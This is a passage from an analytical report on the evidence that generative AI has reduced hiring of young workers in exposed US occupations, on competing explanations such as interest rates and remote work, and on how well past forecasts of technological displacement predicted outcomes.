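| Aged 30 to 49 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | −0.8 | 1.9 |
| Under 30 without a degree | −9.8 | 2.6 |
| Under 30 with a degree | −2.9 | 3.5 |
| Aged 30 to 49 with a degree | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The reliable results are the fall among young workers, especially those without a degree, and the gain among graduates aged 30 to 49. The other estimates are less than about twice their standard errors, so they could easily be chance. Workers under 30 are about a quarter of the workforce, so an 8 percent fall among them would reduce the total by about 2 percent, the entire estimate for all workers.

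This survey points to effects on young people without a bachelor's degree, whereas public worry has concentrated on new graduates. More than a third of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no degree. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, 11.8 percent of workers aged 22 to 27 without a degree hold office and administrative jobs, compared with 9.9 percent of graduates the same age. Office and administrative occupations account for 42 percent of the estimated effect on workers under 30, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computing occupations, where the ratings rose most, account for 2 percent.

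Part of the estimate comes from the comparison occupations, nursing and other hands-on work, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. That growth would make exposed occupations look worse even if employment in them had stayed flat. But employment of young workers did fall by about 9 log points in the most exposed quarter of occupations, while it rose by 3 in the least exposed quarter.

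The estimate for workers under 30 fell from −3.2 for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025 to −8.2 for the three years ending one quarter later. Reduced hiring usually takes longer than that to shrink a workforce. Each figure has a standard error of 2.7, and a government shutdown cancelled the October 2025 survey, so some of the drop is probably noise. AI agents also came into wide use at work in early 2026, but two quarters of data are too few to separate their effect from that of other events that winter. Dominski and colleagues get about 5 percent from a second method that uses every quarter since 2023, and that figure is safer.

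### Unemployment is the wrong place to look for entrants

Massenkoff and McCrory's March 2026 report for Anthropic uses unemployment as its main measure because unemployed people want a job and have not found one. Using the same national survey, it compares the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30 percent who had none. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

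Their test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would have caught a white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 percent. It would probably have missed a rise of half a point, or about 200,000 workers in a group of roughly 40 million.

The larger difficulty is that the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has applied for analyst posts but never held one does not count as an unemployed analyst. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted the people aged 22 to 25 who reported a job they had not had the month before. About 2 percent a month started jobs in occupations with no exposure, and that rate held steady. The rate for highly exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level since ChatGPT appeared. The fall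 is only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such fall.

Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found work elsewhere or gone back to university. Surveys record job changes less reliably than employment. But Dominski and colleagues followed people from one monthly interview to the next and found something similar. Among young workers without a degree, fewer people entered the more exposed occupations. Fewer left them too, though that fall could be chance. The drop in arrivals was mostly among people who had not been working, while the number switching in from other occupations held steady.

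Some workers already in exposed occupations have also been affected. Dominski and colleagues found that unemployment among graduates rose by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of exposure, with no such rise in the years before generative AI. The unemployed graduates had held a job in the occupation and lost or left it. Since the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in the same occupations grew, employers seem to have been replacing some graduates with others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a California study with suggestive evidence that exposed graduates were more likely to be laid off.

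### Little sign of it in the Nordic countries

The best-known study outside the United States is by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. Its 2025 version linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records, and found that chatbots had not changed earnings or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. They cover roughly the first two years after ChatGPT's release and mostly describe people who already had jobs, so hiring could still fall later.

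Dominski and colleagues cite three studies of administrative records from Finland and Norway that found little effect of AI on young workers. But SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, cites research on Britain with results similar to the American ones. If AI alone explained the American gap, a similar gap should appear in other rich countries where office workers use the same tools. That gap may still emerge, or Nordic employers may have used AI differently from American ones, as German employers did with robots. For now, the Nordic results are a reason to give more weight to causes specific to the American labour market.

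Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab track how fast the mix of occupations in the United States is changing. They reason that any major restructuring by AI would alter that mix, and by October 2025 they had found nothing unusual. But if an insurer stops recruiting 23-year-old claims clerks and keeps its 40-year-old ones for longer, its mix of occupations stays the same. The test is therefore much better at detecting the disappearance of an occupation than a change in who enters it.

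### One and a half million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job advertisements and careers, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published an estimate of how many white-collar jobs were never created. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The report describes the missing workers as "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

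The 33.4 million is a naive forecast that was off by 1.5 million. Anything that changed between 2019 and 2026 could have caused the error, and the report cites higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom alongside AI. The estimate also treats white-collar work as one group, so it cannot show whether the exposure ratings identified the right occupations within it.

The report found that the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the wider economy. This share can fall because firms advertise fewer junior jobs or because they advertise more senior ones.

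Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) show how this ambiguity can mislead in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* They studied a widely quoted index that measures growth in hiring of people with AI skills relative to growth in all hiring. The index can rise because AI hiring increases or because other hiring slumps, and it is impossible to tell which without the underlying counts. In European data up to 2024, countries with a higher index had slightly slower employment growth, which looks like displacement. In a newer sample reaching 2025, the link disappeared when the researchers excluded 2021, the year the employment survey changed its method.

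### What else could have caused it

Generative AI arrived at almost the same time as several other changes to office work. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms started cutting the staff they had hired during the pandemic. Remote work had become normal, and some economists think it discourages firms from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. The table shows how the two main American estimates change when researchers account for each of these factors. The payroll column compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The survey column gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, so changes are comparable only within a column.

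| Allowing for | Payroll data, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | National survey, under 30 (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | −17.9 | −8.2 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | – |
| Technology jobs (left out) | almost unchanged | −8.5 |
| Industry | – | −6.6 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −4.4 to −7.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | already in the basic estimate |
| Interest rates, remote work and graduates | −8.0 | – |

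Accounting for interest rates barely changes the results from the payroll data, because the occupations most sensitive to rates are in fields such as construction, which have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects how rates affect goods-producing industries, so it may miss how software companies were affected when raising money from investors became more expensive.

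Remote work matters more, but studies disagree on how much. Lambert and Schindler found in online professional profiles and job advertisements that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring faded to about zero once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on payroll records and still found the link. In the national survey, at least half of the effect remains, though some estimates are no longer statistically significant. Firms that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt AI, so controlling for remote work may remove some of the effect of AI.

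Controlling for education weakens the payroll study's finding more than any other single control. When the study compares occupations with a similar share of graduates, the estimate halves and is only marginally significant. With all three controls, it is not significant. The researchers argue that controlling for education may be a mistake, because AI is best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, and that the true figure therefore lies between the two estimates. The survey offers some support, because its basic comparison already allows for education and still finds a decline. But that decline is mostly among people without degrees, which fits poorly with an explanation based on what graduates learn.

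The dispute about timing is harder to settle. Dominski and colleagues note that a 2026 study by Morgan Frank and colleagues found the market for exposed jobs weakening in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The payroll data show the same thing. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped there, whereas the gap has kept widening for more than three years, even after interest rates came down.

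That argument works well against a short slowdown in hiring, but less well against a long one. Since 2022 American workers of all ages have been leaving their jobs less often, so firms have had fewer vacancies to fill. A general shortage of vacancies hurts most in occupations that people enter at 22 or later, and exposed occupations are more often of this kind because they tend to require a degree. The payroll researchers raise this possibility, but answer that the gap also appears in jobs that do not need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

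Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. They used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to the model from those in which people mostly work with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in delegation, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Working with the model had no such effect on young workers and was associated with small gains for workers over 40. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. However, the records date from 2025 and 2026, when the young workforce had already begun to shrink, and the tasks people delegate to a chatbot may also be the easiest to send abroad or give to older software.

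AI probably accounts for some of the fall in young people's hiring, because the other explanations tested so far reduce the estimates but don't eliminate them. The size of AI's effect is unknown. In the payroll study alone, different defensible choices produce estimates from 8 to 18 points.

### Did the ratings pick the right occupations?

The ratings have been roughly right for young workers. Eloundou and colleagues published theirs in March 2023, early enough to serve as a real forecast. To check whether hindsight had influenced their own scores, Dominski and colleagues substituted those older ratings, and the estimated decline among workers under 30 became slightly larger, at 10.3 log points. An earlier measure by other researchers gave 9.2. Between 2018–19 and 2021–22, before generative AI, the occupations that AI would later affect most were not losing young workers relative to others.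 The ratings therefore identified a change that was not already under way, which Frey and Osborne's had mostly failed to do. However, the earlier period ended in the middle of a hiring boom for office workers, which could have hidden a decline.

But many occupations didn't follow the average pattern. In the payroll data, employment of young workers grew in about 60 percent of occupations in the least exposed fifth and about 30 percent of those in the most exposed fifth. It did about as well in the middle fifth as in the least exposed, and much worse in both of the two most exposed fifths.

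The calculation behind the survey's basic estimate includes exposure and all the workforce characteristics, which together explain 8 percent of the variation between occupations in the growth of their under-30 workforce (R² = 0.08). Exposure alone cannot explain more than that. By the formula used earlier for the BLS projections, an occupation rated more exposed than average would then land in the slower-growing half at most 59 percent of the time. For workers of all ages, the limit is 4 percent of the variation, or 56 percent of the time. The comparable figure for the Oxford ratings was 55 percent on single occupations. Some of the unexplained variation is sampling error in small occupations, so the true figures may be a little higher.

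The ratings also failed to predict differences between occupations near the top of the list. Computing and office work both score very high, but office work contributes far more to the measured decline. Ratings for sales, management and legal occupations rose more than average, but these occupations did not lose young workers as expected. Bharat Chandar, one of the payroll researchers, had already found this kind of split in national data up to early 2025. Within the most exposed quarter of occupations, those with many graduates, such as software development, were growing, while those with few, such as customer service, were shrinking. Predicting that difference in 2023 would have required a judgment about demand for each kind of work.

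Morgan Frank and colleagues also found single ratings weak in an earlier test, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. They compared several exposure measures with state unemployment insurance records for 2010 to 2020. No single measure predicted which occupations had a high risk of unemployment. A combination of them did, but a forecaster would have needed to know in advance how to combine them.

### Did anyone say it would be the young?

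Beginners have so far done worse, at least in the United States, although Frey and Osborne, the best-known forecasters, thought in 2023 that generative AI would benefit them and hurt established workers' pay. There is faint support for the prediction about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had risen somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations among people who stayed with the same employer, but the difference is small beside the gap in employment, and their figures leave out bonuses and shares.

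Some economists have proposed theories in which AI harms beginners first. Dominski and colleagues name three such papers, including Autor and Thompson's on expertise, which share the idea that AI can do the simpler tasks through which newcomers learn a job. All three are dated 2025, by which time young people's hiring into exposed occupations had already fallen behind, so the papers are better read as explanations of the pattern than as predictions.

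The Burning Glass Institute's *How GenAI Could Change The Value of Expertise*, a summary of work with Harvard Business School, warned that entry-level roles might shrink in fields that take a long time to learn, while AI might open other specialised jobs to people without technical skills. In the national survey, however, the losses are largest in customer service and clerical work, which take less time to learn than law or engineering.

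Older research was a better guide than any of these. Hunt and Hunt expected robots to reduce factory hiring rather than cause many layoffs, and Dauth and colleagues later found this pattern in Germany. In 1986 the National Research Council's panel warned that newcomers to clerical work might struggle to find a first job. This work relied on the fact that not hiring someone is cheaper and easier than dismissing someone, whatever the technology.

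## Is AI different enough that the past record does not apply?

AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies in several ways, but most of the differences make it harder to predict who will lose work. They are poor grounds for trusting current forecasts more than the old ones. The argument from the record goes like this:

1. Earlier forecasts of which workers a technology would displace were weak.
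2. Forecasters now use similar methods for generative AI.
3. Nothing about AI makes those methods work better or worse than before.
4. So current forecasts deserve about as much confidence as the earlier ones.

Most of the dispute is over whether AI is different, but the claims about old forecasts and current methods are only partly true too.

### Old forecasts and current methods

Earlier forecasts did poorly at predicting which single occupations would lose jobs, when, and how many, but did better with broad groups such as office and factory work. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt a forecast that the number of paralegals will halve by 2032, but a weaker reason to doubt one that office jobs will grow more slowly than nursing jobs.

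The methods are indeed similar. Eloundou and colleagues scored lists of tasks from O*NET, as Frey and Osborne's workshop had. The main novelty is that people already use AI at work, so economists can check the scores against behaviour within a few years. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which of them they did, and for which they used AI. They then compared the answers with six exposure measures:

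| Exposure measure | Share of the differences in AI use between occupations that it explains (percent) |
|---|---|
| Crowd ratings of tasks suited to machine learning (2018) | 0.6 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, counting only what the model does alone | 4.5 |
| Similarity between AI patents and tasks (2020) | 22.8 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, half weight for tasks that need extra software | 40.2 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, full weight for those tasks | 49.6 |
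| Survey linking AI applications to human abilities (2021) | 52.9 |

The best of these figures are high compared with the past record. But they describe who uses AI, and the people who use a technology are often not the ones who lose work to it. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings predict that 54 percent of receptionists would use AI, but 8 percent do. For customer service representatives, the ratings predict 61 percent, but 30 percent use it. Some of these gaps are probably noise, since occupations with as few as 20 respondents were included, but AI use in clerical jobs is repeatedly lower than predicted.

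Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills or face privacy rules. Yet office and customer service jobs account for much of the measured fall in the number of young workers, possibly because companies can automate tasks without their workers using AI. For example, an insurer whose software answers the phone needs fewer representatives, even if the remaining ones never use a chatbot. A survey of workers' own AI use would miss this effect.

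The personal computer is a useful precedent because early use of AI in the United States follows much the same pattern by education and occupation as early use of the PC, according to research cited in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026). Highly educated people took up the PC early, and professional work kept growing while typists' jobs disappeared. AI use also rises with education in the EU, where 49 percent of highly educated people used it in 2025, compared with 22 percent of those with little education.

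Records of chatbot conversations, the other new kind of evidence, are less reliable than they look. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. The software that classifies conversations put more than 15 percent of ChatGPT's under editing documents, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. It may well count a lawyer polishing a contract as an editor.

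### Does AI spread faster?

AI has spread faster than the personal computer, and probably faster than the internet. Bick, Blandin and Deming made the standard comparison in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), counting from the first mass-market version of each technology: the IBM PC, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic, and ChatGPT. The last figure for AI in the table comes from Harvard's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses later rounds of the same researchers' survey.

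| Technology | Start | Years until about 20 percent used it | Years until about 40 percent used it | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981 | 3 | 12 | 66 percent after 20 years |
| Internet | April 1995 | 2 | 5 | 75 percent after 20 years |
| Generative AI | November 2022 | – | 2 | 61 percent after less than 4 years |

Whether AI has spread faster than earlier technologies depends on the starting dates. Esposito and Zhang date AI from February 2019, with OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, and the PC from 1977. On those dates, AI reached 39 to 45 percent of adults in its fifth and sixth years, and the internet had reached that share of households by its fifth. PC ownership took 22 years to reach that share and household electricity took 26. So AI spread faster than the PC on either set of dates, but faster than the internet only with the later date for AI.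 The later date seems more consistent, because both comparisons date the internet from 1995, when universities had already been using it for years.

AI's lead in speed of adoption is smaller and less certain at work. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that AI had spread through workplaces only as fast as the PC. The 2026 journal version raised the estimate of weekly use at work in late 2024 from 23 to 27 percent of workers and concluded that AI had spread faster. Harvard's tracker now shows AI spreading through workplaces three times as fast as the PC, measured at the point where each had reached about 44 percent of workers.

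By August 2026, however, the share using AI at work was 40.5 percent. It had been about 41 percent in the same survey the previous November, according to a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), so work use had not grown in nine months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists surveys with conflicting results on the direction of change.

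People who use AI may be using it more often. The share of American adults who use it at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, according to Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*. But workers spend only 5.3 percent of all working hours using it. Spread over the 40.5 percent who use it at all, that is

0.053 ÷ 0.405 ≈ 0.13

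or about five hours of a 40-hour week. The time they report saving comes to 2.1 percent of all working hours. If employers turned every saved hour into job cuts and sold no more than before, about one job in fifty would go.

AI has also spread fast partly because it builds on earlier technology. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from a company that sells AI, points out that AI runs on equipment people already have and that people can use it without special training. A PC cost a month's pay or more, and people had to learn to use it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes the PC, the internet, the smartphone and AI as each spreading faster than the one before. The internet was spreading at record speed in 1999, yet travel agents' jobs took many years to disappear.

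The speed of change mainly affects how losses are divided between existing workers and new entrants. At average American rates, retirement and other exits from the labour force let an occupation halve in about 14 years without forcing anyone out. Robots in Germany left fewer jobs for young people while existing workers mostly kept theirs, in large part because the change was that slow. If AI halved an occupation in five years, employers would have to dismiss people, and this part of the record would be a bad guide. So far, despite AI's rapid adoption, the losses have come mainly through reduced hiring.

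### Forecasts of what AI can do were too slow

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI's abilities and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, included his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most:

| What was to happen | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
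| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |

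Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

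Other trackers reach the opposite conclusion because they grade different forecasts. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, covers the most prominent public claims and counts four misses among five settled predictions. All four were too early: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

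These verdicts are compatible because Todd looked mostly at test scores, while three of the ledger's four misses are about work. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI's abilities arrived years earlier than forecast without bringing job losses forward. The finding supports Todd's 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but readers can check it because the forecasts are dated and the outcomes are public.

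### Does faster progress help a forecast of who is hit?

Forecasts would be easier to correct for faster progress if AI improved evenly. If every ability arrived three years early, occupations would become exposed in the same order, and a forecaster could simply bring the dates forward. The exposure measures offer some support for this correction. In 2023, ratings that counted only what a language model could do alone were nearly useless for predicting use. Ratings that assumed rapid progress, by giving full credit for software nobody had built yet, were about eleven times better.

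But the surprises have been uneven. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 28 years before the researchers' median guess, while self-driving cars missed Sergey Brin's date by years. Forecasts that are too late for some abilities and too early for others rank jobs in the wrong order. Frey and Osborne's 2013 ratings of programmers and truck drivers depended on which abilities they expected machines to gain first, and knowing that experts' forecasts are too late on average wouldn't have told them which expectations to change. On balance, fast progress makes forecasts of who will be displaced less reliable, because a list of exposed jobs goes out of date sooner.

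AI's breadth also makes displacement harder to forecast. The 1980s forecasters of robots had only a short list of tasks to get right. Bick and colleagues find that in four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, though no single task has a usage rate above 70 percent. Use varies widely even among people doing nearly the same job. Occupation explains under 18 percent of the differences in who uses AI, and the best exposure scores explain only about half of that. If AI eventually becomes able to do most tasks, nearly every job will be exposed, and who loses work will depend on costs, the law and where customers insist on a person, none of which task lists include.

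### Slow organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the main reason to expect AI to follow the older pattern anyway. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology's abilities will. In their example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat this delay as a starting point for analysis, since people can also reform trials.

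Their essay announces a research organisation built around this view, so it states a position and offers little new evidence on jobs. Evidence elsewhere fits the view fairly well. According to Allen, about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and according to Esposito and Zhang, 24 percent were using it by October 2026. In South Korea, where AI use is about twice the American level, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that users saved 3.8 percent of their working time but used it to make their work easier instead of producing more. Employers who do not see the saved time have no reason to cut staff because of it.

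Firms that are slow to adopt AI may not protect their workers for long, though. A slow insurer can lose customers to a new one that never hired claims clerks, and its own clerks can suffer as a result, much as Dutch factory workers did when their employers' competitors bought robots.

The argument that AI is a normal technology does not make forecasts any more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too, but their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns that normal doesn't mean predictable. If who is displaced depends on habits, rules and management, which vary from firm to firm, a forecaster needs to know about those as well as about tasks.

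### Could AI take the new jobs too?

Earlier technologies also created work that people did better than machines, and this absorbed many of the workers who would otherwise have gone into shrinking occupations. If AI can learn new tasks as they appear, new work may no longer absorb them. Computers took over the work of keypunch operators in a couple of decades. AI might take over new kinds of work in a few years, and would then also displace people who had already moved out of an exposed occupation.

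The best evidence against the view that AI is different is what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. New kinds of work often begin without a settled idea of what a good job looks like, so people may keep that work while the gap lasts. But this assumes AI will remain bad at open-ended tasks, and forecasters have recently been wrong several times about what AI would remain bad at.

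Some readers will discount all of this because people said similar things about earlier machines. Herbert Simon, who was perceptive in 1960 about what people would still do best, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists this prediction alongside several by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The site collects failures, so it can't show how often such claims come true. Simon was wrong because the machines of 1985 couldn't do the work. Finding out whether today's machines can requires testing them, since past exaggeration doesn't show what they can do.

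### Four technologies

The record itself is thin. It covers electricity, computers, robots and the internet, and even a pattern that held in all four would not be certain to hold for AI. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula from probability theory, gives a rough idea of how far so few cases can go. If something has happened in all n cases so far, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

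(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With four cases, the formula gives a chance of 5/6, or 83 percent. Computers, robots and the internet all depend on the same electronics, so it may be fairer to count them as one case, which leaves two cases and lowers the chance to 3/4. The formula also assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which is what people dispute about AI. The hundreds of occupations in each study don't make up for having so few cases, because they all went through the same recessions and faced the same machines.

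Most of the data are American, and results elsewhere have sometimes differed, as with robots in Germany. The forecasts are also a selected set, except for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, which cover all causes of job change rather than a single technology. The claim that earlier forecasts were weak therefore has numerical support only from those projections and a few published rankings, such as Blinder's and Frey and Osborne's.
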